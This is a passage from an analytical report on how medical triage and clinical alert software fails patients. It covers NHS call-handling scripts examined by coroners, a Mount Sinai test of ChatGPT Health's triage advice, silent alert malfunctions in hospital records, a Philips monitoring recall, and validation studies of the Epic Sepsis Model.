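In *Oscar Keenan*, the coroner (Leach, 2025) mainly blamed the algorithm, which she considered ineffective for a deteriorating newborn, particularly one with altered breathing and sepsis. She also criticised handlers' total reliance on it, since they had no clinical training to help them recognise an emergency.

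South Central Ambulance Service, which had taken the call, blamed the way it was used. An auditor who reviewed the call two days after the death found that the handler should have asked more about Oscar's breathing, and should have consulted a clinician if the answer remained unclear. The auditor also concluded that the parents' description warranted a Category 2 ambulance. The service complained that nobody had asked it for evidence before the inquest.

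In its reply to Leach's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025), NHS England agreed that the handler should have involved a clinician, partly because Oscar's breathing was audible on the call. But it concluded that the algorithm had "functioned as intended", that his symptoms did not meet the criteria for a Category 1 or 2 ambulance, and that no changes were needed. Oscar's father had said that Oscar was not behaving normally, which led to the GP's call.

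The ambulance service and NHS England therefore disagreed about whether Oscar qualified for a Category 2 ambulance. NHS England may have been judging the answers the handler selected, while the auditor was judging the answers he should have selected. Replaying the auditor's answers on the version of the script used that day could settle the matter. A Category 2 result would mean the main error was in the questioning, while a result that was still a GP within an hour would mean Leach was right about the script.

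Two triage systems assigned different priorities to Theo Tuikubulau, a three-year-old who died in Devon on 8 July 2022 of sepsis caused by a streptococcal infection. His mother had made several calls to 999 and 111. She had described his lips as "a little blue" and said he was fighting for every breath. The local 999 service used a commercial script, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), and assigned Category 1, while the 111 service used NHS Pathways and assigned Category 2. The inquest jury found that missed opportunities for earlier treatment had contributed to his death.

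Wiltshire (2026), in *Theo Tuikubulau*, criticised the difference between the scripts rather than how the handlers used them. She quoted a September 2025 letter in which NHS England acknowledged that NHS Pathways does not specifically check for blue or grey lips, and that mentioning them would not by itself trigger Category 1. MPDS treats the same sign as evidence of ineffective breathing if the caller volunteers it.

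NHS England then changed its position. In its March 2026 reply to Wiltshire's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, it argued that no change was needed because both systems would have given Theo the highest category. It added that sending a Category 1 ambulance to every patient with any blueness could delay help for the most seriously ill. Wiltshire asked how this fitted with the inquest evidence that both systems had triaged Theo correctly but reached different outcomes. In June, NHS England explained that a child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness should be recorded as unconscious. Test calls had confirmed that both systems then produce Category 1. NHS England promised to remind 111 and 999 services how to record such cases by the end of the month.

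This reply attributes the problem to the handler rather than the script, but it does not fully answer Wiltshire. The letter also shows that the difference Wiltshire identified remains for a conscious child who is "fighting for breath". MPDS assigns Category 1 whether or not the child is conscious, while NHS Pathways may assign Category 2 if the child is conscious.

In several of these replies, the main safeguard is the handler's duty to find a clinician. This depends on someone without clinical training realising that a call is beyond them, which is hardest when they do not know that a symptom is dangerous. South Central Ambulance Service described an earlier death in which a caller mentioned grey lips. The software did not take them into account, and the handler did not understand their significance. After the service told staff about the case, at least one handler passed a call to a clinician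 because of the patient's lip colour. This single example suggests that teaching staff about a particular sign can help, but the service told them about this one only after a patient had died.

By July 2019, coroners investigating 11 deaths since 2015 had called for changes to NHS Pathways, according to a news report summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *34 patients die after multiple warnings about national 999 IT system dismissed* (2019). This count does not measure how often the script fails, because many people given too low a priority survive and coroners do not investigate every death. Comparing it with millions of calls would make the system look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

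### Testing a health chatbot

Patients use a health chatbot directly, without a call handler. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested it within days. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the test, which used 60 short descriptions of patients. The researchers wrote each of 30 medical scenarios twice, once with measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results and once without.

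Three physicians judged how urgently the patient in each vignette needed care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest were borderline cases with two acceptable levels. The researchers submitted each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a companion playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

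In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 responses concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. During peer review, the researchers tested four more familiar emergencies, and ChatGPT Health sent every patient to an emergency department.

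| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 17% (33 of 192). Both this figure and the 52% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is a reliable estimate of the failure rate in real emergencies. In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues, one referee made a similar objection and added that 960 responses overstated the breadth of the test, because the variations had little effect on the advice. Asking about the same asthma attack 32 times reveals a consistent error but provides little evidence about other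 illnesses.

The asthma error is still serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen was low, they could breathe out at only about 62% of their best rate, and carbon dioxide was building up in their blood. Together, these signs pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often said that the attack needed prompt attention, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Unlike the handler who took the calls about Roman Barr, the chatbot had the critical information and misjudged it.

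The model was not cautious enough with asthma but was already overcautious with mild illnesses, so making it more cautious in every case would not solve the problem. Of its responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home, 65% recommended unnecessary care, rising to 95% when the message contained no measurements.

The researchers also found that remarks playing down the symptoms could influence the advice in borderline cases, where the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of these shifts must have stayed within the range the physicians accepted, since only about 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below it. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the remarks had no statistically significant effect on under-triage. The test therefore gives little evidence that a reassuring companion can make the chatbot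 overlook an obvious emergency.

ChatGPT Health was also supposed to display a link to a suicide crisis line when a user was at high risk. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The counts support the weaker conclusion that the alert was unreliable whether or not the user had identified a method of suicide. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the user had identified a method and in 25 of 128 when the user had not, which is nearly the same rate. For one patient with an identified method, it appeared all 16 times when the message omitted laboratory results and vital signs and never when the message included them, so irrelevant test results could apparently suppress it.

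The referees also questioned whether the messages resembled those of real patients. Each message presented the information in an orderly list and required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients would provide less complete information, so the chatbot was unlikely to perform better in practice. That is plausible, but the chatbot may have performed worse in the study because it could not ask questions. The researchers acknowledged that only tests with realistic messages could settle the question. The results also apply only to the model that ChatGPT Health used on 9–11 January 2026, listed in the study log as a version of GPT-5 mini, and may not hold for its successors.

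Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* summarises a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) that examined what happens when people have to describe the problem themselves. The researchers gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model, and others used whatever resources they normally would. The models identified likely conditions and gave accurate advice on urgency when given the scenarios directly, but their accuracy fell sharply when participants supplied the information.

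Participants left out details or misinterpreted the replies, while the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or gave inconsistent answers to similar symptoms. The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill, so the study cannot show how frightened patients or parents would behave. It does show why a chatbot's score on complete vignettes is insufficient evidence of safety, since these vignettes don't test whether the chatbot can find out details a user leaves out, such as a patient's blue lips.

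## When the alert never fires: broken rules and disabled steps

In many of the telephone cases, the danger sign never entered the software in a form that could raise the patient's priority. An alert can also fail to appear when the record has the necessary information and the rule is medically sound. Every rule depends on things outside it, such as the code for a drug, the list of brands that contain it, the name of a clinic, or a setting that turns the rule on. Staff change these constantly, usually for reasons unrelated to the alert, and a change can stop a correct rule from matching the right patients.

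The software seldom reports an error when this happens. If a rule looks for a drug's old code, it treats a patient with the new code as not taking the drug, so the rule ends normally without producing an alert.

### Two silent alerts in Boston

The amiodarone alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed in this way from November 2009 until February 2013, when it did not appear during a demonstration. Wright and colleagues later estimated how many alerts the fault had prevented. They fitted a model to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends. The model predicted that a working rule would have produced 33,293 alerts during the fault. The actual number was 23,519, which is 9,774 (29%) fewer. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear many times for one person.

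This discovery led the team to plot the firing rates of all 201 active alerts in the hospital's outpatient record. The graph for one alert stood out immediately. The alert suggested a lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months who had no lead result from the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The alert's firing rate dropped abruptly in 2009, reached zero, and recovered just as abruptly in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four worked throughout.

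The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts, about 208 a day. Far fewer children than that were affected, because the record repeated the alert whenever a new user opened the chart or someone changed it. Some doctors would also have ordered the test without a reminder, so the estimate does not measure how many children missed the test.

The cause was hard to find. The hospital required its engineers to document every rule change in a separate database, but the database showed no change to this rule since 2006. The way the record stored ages and lead results had not changed either. The team read the source code and discovered an automatic audit log that few people knew about. It contained several edits from around the times when the alert stopped and restarted, but because of a defect in the log, the team could not work out their order or exact dates. The team finally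 asked for backup tapes from a month before the fault and a month after, and compared the versions of the rule.

Someone had added two conditions, one for the patient's sex and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the alert could not appear for any child. Someone later removed both conditions. Nobody documented either change, so the hospital discovered the failure, which had lasted more than two years, only after the alert was working again.

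Wright and colleagues suspected that an engineer had opened this rule by mistake, intending to edit another. They could not confirm this, but it would explain why someone added a smoking condition to an alert for two-year-olds. It would also explain why testing missed the error, because the engineer would have tested the intended rule, and the hospital had no procedure for retesting the others. The change database showed no edit to this rule, so an investigator who relied on it alone would have missed the change.

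The other two faults in the series produced wrong alerts, which users reported almost at once. The software upgrade that led to a mammogram reminder for a baby boy also caused a surge in alerts. While the fault lasted, the system produced 1,240,017 alerts, more than three times the expected 380,835. In the fourth case, an outside service that sorts drugs into classes stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a type of drug that helps prevent clots, after a server restart. For 19 days, alerts in the record prompted doctors to prescribe an antiplatelet to heart patients who were already taking one.

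### Why rules break

In the same paper's survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 93% had experienced a malfunction, which suggests that Boston was not unusual. Eleven reported four or more malfunctions a year. The most common contributing factors were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each mentioned by 18 respondents. Twelve mentioned rules that someone had switched on or off by mistake. None was totally confident that their hospital would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

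In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected a larger set of malfunctions from interviews, an online form, alert logs and the comments clinicians typed when dismissing alerts. They excluded 14 unclear or irrelevant reports and sorted the remaining 68 malfunctions, from 14 American sites, by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design, but an error in building the rule | 14 | An analyst entered the wrong minimum age for a screening alert |
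| Error in the design | 11 | A rule for patients on heparins left out one group of heparins |
| New code or term missing from the rule | 10 | A rule did not include a new form of an epilepsy drug |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Move from one computer system to another | 7 | An unfinished rule went live with a tested batch |
| Changed values or units | 6 | The record began to store weight in kilograms instead of pounds |
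| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service stopped working |
| Alert text that did not match the rule | 3 | The text mentioned the problem list, but the rule also used past visits |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Nobody switched on a flu vaccine alert for the season |
| Change to a component that several rules shared | 1 | A correction to a list of heart diagnoses fixed one rule and broke another |

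Of the 68 malfunctions, 33 were alerts that appeared when they should not have, and 18 were alerts that failed to appear when they should have. Another 14 displayed the wrong text or action, and 3 slowed the record down. Users found 37 of the malfunctions, so this collection, too, probably underrepresents silent faults. It also overlaps with other studies, as several of its examples closely match the Boston cases. It is useful as a list of what to check, but it cannot show how often each cause occurs.

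A single change can stop some alerts from firing and make others fire too often. Suppose a rule recommends a blood test for everyone taking a certain drug. If the pharmacy changes the drug's code, the rule no longer matches those patients and the alert disappears. If the laboratory changes the test's code instead, the rule no longer detects completed tests, and the alert keeps appearing for patients who have already been tested. Complaints about a burst of false alerts are therefore a good reason to check every other rule that uses the same code or service, because some may have stopped firing.

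Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 had been present since the rule went live and 31 began later. If an alert once worked, the team investigating it can look for whatever changed around the time it stopped, but if it never worked, the change history will contain no such event and the team has to compare the rule with its original specification.

### Heart recordings that nobody reviewed

The most serious documented failure of this kind involved a heart-monitoring service from Philips. Patients with irregular heartbeats that come and go wear a sensor patch outside hospital. The Monitoring Service Application, software from Philips's subsidiary Braemar Manufacturing, analyses the recordings. A cardiology technician then reviews the events, and the service notifies the patient's doctor of those that meet certain criteria.

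Some events never reached a technician because a software step called Secondary Analysis was switched off from July 2022 to July 2024, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The sensors had recorded the events and the software had received them, so the failure lay between detection and human review.

Some of the events met the criteria for notifying a doctor. According to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, these included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, abnormally fast rhythms from the upper or lower chambers, and heart block, in which electrical signals between the chambers are delayed or blocked. The service is not meant for patients whose rhythm problems may be life-threatening and require monitoring in hospital. But doctors may use such a recording to find out whether a patient is in that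 group, and a report with missing events could falsely reassure them.

The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reports of death related to the fault, and gave the recall its most serious classification. The notice does not describe the individual cases, so readers cannot tell how many of these patients a timely notification would have helped. The true number of injuries and deaths could be higher, because doctors had little reason to connect a patient's deterioration with the monitoring service until they learned of the fault.

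The FDA lists the cause as "use error", while Philips (2025) described the problem as a "software configuration issue". Both could be true if someone chose the wrong setting. The FDA says the recall involved a single copy of the software, which suggests that the company ran it centrally and that the "user" was one of its own employees rather than someone in a doctor's office. The FDA notes that it may revise a recorded cause until a recall ends.

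Neither description gives the root cause. An investigator would still need to know who switched the step off and why, whether the software displayed a warning, and why nobody noticed for two years. The recall covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault apparently persisted through several updates, each a chance to check that every step was running.

Philips said it had acted fast on signals from its monitoring of products already in use, but it did not say when those signals appeared. The company wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended in July. It may have spent some of that time identifying the affected patients, but by the time it wrote, a patient whose recording dated from July 2022 had gone 29 months without a complete report.

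The published dates for the recall differ. The FDA's record shows that the company initiated it on 18 December 2024 and that it was posted on 23 December. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's database gave a start date of 20 November, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* stated that Philips had alerted healthcare providers in November. The FDA announced the recall publicly on 13 January 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025). Most likely, the recall formally began in November and the FDA later changed its database to show the date of the recall letter. It is also possible that Philips sent some customers an earlier message. Both FDA pages date the letter to 18 December, so that is the best-supported date for when doctors learned of the fault.

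The scale is also unclear because the FDA's record lists about 130,000 items and 41,282 customers without identifying the items. Fierce Biotech took them to be sensor patches, but they could also be monitoring prescriptions, which Philips offered to reprocess.

The company still had the recordings, so it could analyse them again. Doctors' practices logged in to a secure website, where each found a list of its affected patients and could request reprocessing for any or all of them. Philips then posted either a report of what had changed or a notice that nothing had changed.

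This procedure had two weaknesses. Philips did not contact patients, so a patient would learn of a missed event only if the practice read the letter, requested the analysis and passed on the result. The company also put newly discovered urgent events in the same summary report instead of notifying practices through its usual channels. Even if an event from 2022 is no longer an emergency, the patient may still have the underlying condition and not be receiving treatment for it.

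Comparing the number of events received each week with the number that reached a technician might have exposed the fault much sooner, because the ratio should change when an analysis step stops running. Whether anyone would have noticed the change depends on the percentage of events lost, which neither the FDA nor Philips has published.

### Watching the firing rate

Counting alerts is the simplest way to detect a rule that has stopped firing. One hospital in the 2018 collection used an outside service to judge whether doctors' orders for scans were appropriate. A connection failed, and for four days doctors saw no alerts and didn't complain. The hospital discovered the failure because an automatic monitor detected that the rule's alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to none.

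Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for malfunctioning alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital that used the Epic record system. One researcher inspected graphs of the firing rates of 226 alerts that the hospital had built itself, covering January 2010 to July 2015, and marked 21 as abnormal. Four were malfunctions that staff had not known about. Eight reflected legitimate changes, such as the end of a drug shortage, and nine remained unexplained.

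Three of the four malfunctions had silenced an alert, each for a mundane reason:

- An alert reminded staff to record the height of patients with blood cancers, because many chemotherapy doses depend on it. The alert applied to one clinic's entry in the record system. In March 2014 the hospital retired that entry for administrative reasons, and the alert stopped. Kassakian (2016), in *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*, the thesis behind the study, adds that a notice of the change had gone out, but analysts received over 200 such notices a month and had to judge for themselves which ones mattered.
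- Staff switched off a flu vaccination alert after each season and had to remember to switch it on again. In two seasons nobody did, because the analyst responsible was on leave both times.
- An alert directed doctors who ordered the anticoagulant enoxaparin to a standard set of orders. It looked for a dummy entry in the drug list, which pharmacy staff accidentally replaced with the real drug. The alert fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than 10. It did not reach zero, because a few doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favourites.

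The published dates for the enoxaparin fault conflict. Kassakian and colleagues place the drop in alerts in May 2015, but its proposed cause, a change to the drug list, in July. One of the dates may be wrong, and the pharmacy staff recognised the error as theirs. Even so, an investigator should resolve such a conflict before accepting the explanation.

The fourth malfunction affected an alert for heart patients who were not on an antiplatelet drug. In October 2010, someone expanded the list of drugs that would suppress the alert, which should have made it fire less often. Instead, its firing rate at least doubled that same day, and nobody could explain why.

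An alert that stops for unexplained reasons can be forgotten entirely. One alert, for patients in a particular health plan, stopped in September 2012. In late 2015, an analyst built an almost identical one without knowing that the first existed. The researchers could not establish why the old alert had stopped, partly because the record system overwrote the previous version of a rule with each edit.

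The study found four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert active for one month), or about 1.2 a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be 3.8 a year. The study included only alerts that were still active when it ended, so it would have missed any broken alert that the hospital had already retired.

Nobody can inspect hundreds of graphs every week, so the researchers also tried control charts, which flag unusual counts automatically. The simplest version assumes that alerts occur independently at a steady average rate, so the standard deviation of the weekly count, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average. A rule that averages 40 alerts a week has a standard deviation of about 6.3. The lower limit is three standard deviations below the average, or about 21 alerts. A week with 15 alerts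 would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the chart flags a sharp fall within a week. The charts also flagged smaller, persistent changes, such as eight consecutive counts on the same side of the average.

Only 154 of the Oregon alerts were stable enough to chart. The charts flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 chartable alerts that the researcher had marked by eye. The paper reports this as a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, but these figures measure agreement with one person's judgement of the graphs, not how well the charts found real faults. The charts caught three of the four confirmed malfunctions and could not be used for the seasonal flu alert. Nobody investigated the 44 alerts that only the charts flagged. Checking all 62 to find the three known faults would have meant reviewing about one new alert a month over five and a half years.

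Control charts are much weaker for rare alerts. If a rule averages fewer than nine alerts a week, the formula gives a lower limit below zero, so even a week with no alerts cannot cross it. A working rule that averages two alerts a week has a chance of e^−2, or about 13.5%, of producing none in a given week, so it will be silent for about seven weeks a year. In a hospital with 200 such rules, about 27 would be silent in any given week even if all of them were working.

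Monitoring a rare alert therefore takes longer. If a working rule would produce six alerts on average in a given period, the chance that it produces none is e^−6, or about 0.25%. The table shows how long it takes to reach six expected alerts at different firing rates.

| Average alerts per week | Lower limit for one week | Chance of a silent week | Silence needed to reach six expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
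| 40 | 21 | Practically zero | About 1 day |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.005% | About 4 days |
| 2 | None | 13.5% | 3 weeks |
| 0.25 (about one a month) | None | 78% | 24 weeks |

An alert for a rare and deadly condition could therefore be broken for almost six months before the lack of alerts became suspicious. Even the six-alert standard would falsely flag a working rule about once every six weeks in a system with 200 rules that each average two alerts a week.

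Slow declines can be easier to detect than they look if current counts are compared with counts from before the fault. The Boston amiodarone alert should have fired about 196 times a week on average during the fault, which gives a lower limit of 154, but it averaged about 138. A weekly chart based on the years before the code changed would probably have flagged the problem long before the demonstration. The hospital might have needed wider limits, because one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly, which makes real counts vary more than the formula assumes. If the software had kept recalculating the average from recent weeks, the average would have fallen along with the alert count. The Oregon charts had a similar flaw, because they used one average for the whole study, including any months when the alert was broken.

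A rule that has been faulty since its first day has no period of correct operation for comparison, so its firing rate may look steady. Tests with simulated patients are better at finding such faults. The firing rate can also change when the rule has no fault, for instance when a clinic begins to see different patients.

When an alert is rare, hospitals can monitor the data its rule uses, which are often far more plentiful than the alerts. One medical center in the 2018 collection had an alert for patients who had taken the epilepsy drug carbamazepine for a year without a blood test for its level. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the pharmacy added it to the drug list, but nobody added it to the rule. An analyst reviewing prescriptions for the drugs in the hospital's rules saw a sudden dip in an older brand, Tegretol-XR, and found that doctors had switched to Equetro. The dip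 appeared as soon as prescribing changed, but the first missing alert would not have been due until a patient had taken Equetro for a year.

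## When the model misses the patient: poor validation

A predictive model can give a low score to a patient who is becoming dangerously ill even when it runs on time, on complete data, and with the settings the hospital intended. An alert rule that fails to fire, by contrast, usually has something broken in it, such as an outdated drug code. To judge a model's miss, an investigator needs to know how often the model gives low scores to patients in danger, and whether the hospital had good evidence about this before relying on it. That evidence comes from validation, in which researchers compare a model's scores with what later happened to the patients. A badly designed validation can make a weak model look strong, as happened with one of the most widely used models in American hospitals.

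### The Epic Sepsis Model

The software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model scores each adult patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version used penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each piece of information about the patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the formula less likely to pick up chance patterns in the records used to build it.

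Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on the score threshold for an alert, so it cannot by itself show how many patients with sepsis a hospital will miss.

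To build the model, Epic used billing codes to identify past patients with sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, objected to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis or billed for it, the training data labelled that patient as not having it.

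### The Michigan test

Singh and his colleagues published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They used the records of 27,697 adults who stayed at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The researchers set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range.

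NHLBI, which funded the research, reports in its summary, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, that 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
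| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The lack of an alert gave little reassurance, because it lowered a patient's chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%, or about 1 in 18.

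The model had an AUC of 0.63 and detected only a third of sepsis cases. NHLBI misread the AUC as a detection rate when it described the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". This is a natural mistake, and an inquiry could make it too.

A lower threshold would have found more of the 1,709 but produced more false alerts. A threshold of 0 would have found them all by flagging everyone, with 29,775 additional false alerts, or about 17 for each extra case. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off at less extreme thresholds, using Epic's revised model in nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Their study covered 198,494 visits, 5,832 of them with sepsis. The approximate counts below were calculated by applying their published rates to those totals.

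| | Higher threshold | Threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 11% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 3,500 | 4,810 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 2,330 | 1,030 |
| False alerts | 14,000 | 37,300 |

The lower threshold finds about 1,300 more patients and adds about 23,000 false alerts, or 18 for each extra patient. A hospital could reasonably choose either setting, depending on how many staff it has to check the flagged patients. An investigator should find out who chose the setting and whether they knew roughly how many patients it would miss.

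### Epic's objections

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and it recommended a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses.

A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts, but the number of missed patients would have stayed at 1,709 or risen, because a patient whose score never reached 6 could not have reached 7 or 8. The point about tuning is fairer, since a study with one threshold at one hospital cannot show how the model performs everywhere. An investigator can also check whether the hospital where the patient was harmed did any tuning.

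Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and these 183 were the ones who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic and its critics were citing the same result, which amounts to one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations flagged. Jercich's article states that the model identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, but 7% is 183 divided by all 2,552 patients with sepsis, including those whom clinicians treated in time. The model must have identified a higher percentage of the patients whom clinicians missed.

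Differing definitions of sepsis explain much of the gap between the two AUCs. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. According to the University of Michigan, he said the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. Epic had measured how well the model predicted when clinicians would act, while Michigan had measured how well it predicted sepsis as clinically defined. A hospital that wants to catch sepsis that nobody has noticed needs the second kind of evidence.

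### Scores given after clinicians had begun to act

A model can also appear to predict sepsis when it is responding to a doctor's existing suspicion. Suppose a patient has a score of 3 at 08:00. At 09:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so the score rises to 8 at 09:15. At 11:00 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation that counts every score before 11:00 will record a success with 105 minutes of warning, but one that stops counting at 09:00, when the doctor acted, will record a miss.

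Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model changed depending on which scores they counted. They used the records of 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUC was 0.62 when they counted scores up to the point where a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture order, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. It was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, when they excluded all scores from after clinicians had recognised the condition.

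The 0.62 is almost identical to the 0.63 from 2021. The University of Michigan had said the earlier study excluded scores generated after a clinician intervened, but the similarity suggests that some of those scores remained.

In reply, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Whether sepsis alerts save lives is a separate question from whether they come before a doctor suspects sepsis. An alert that follows a doctor's first order might still speed up the rest of the treatment, but it cannot protect a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

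To make this check, an investigator needs the times of the first orders for blood cultures, antibiotics and lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis) for every patient in the validation. The investigator then discards every score from after the earliest of those orders and recalculates the results. It is also useful to compare the timing of scores and orders for other patients on the harmed patient's ward. If their scores usually rose only after a doctor had ordered tests, the model was confirming what staff already suspected, which may have made it seem more dependable than it was.

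### The revised model and the differences between hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records.

Wong and colleagues tested the revised model at four US health systems that had retrained it in this way. Their data covered 227,091 encounters, including 7,401 with sepsis, from August 2023 to March 2025. To compare the sites, they fixed sensitivity at 60% by adjusting the threshold at each one. The last row of the table is calculated from their results.

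| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
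| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The revised model did better than the original at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The revised model also largely passed the treatment-timing check, as its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

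The results from Mass General Brigham are less clear. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. They still concluded that performance had not deteriorated significantly, perhaps because another measure, which gives more weight to positive predictive value, improved. Both changes may have occurred because the second comparison covered a sicker group of patients, among whom sepsis is more common but harder to pick out.

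Many hospitals have not switched to the revised model. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 healthcare organisations using the original model and 78 using the revised one. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Investigators therefore cannot assume that a death in 2025 involved the revised model, and hospitals still using the original cannot rely on the 2026 results.

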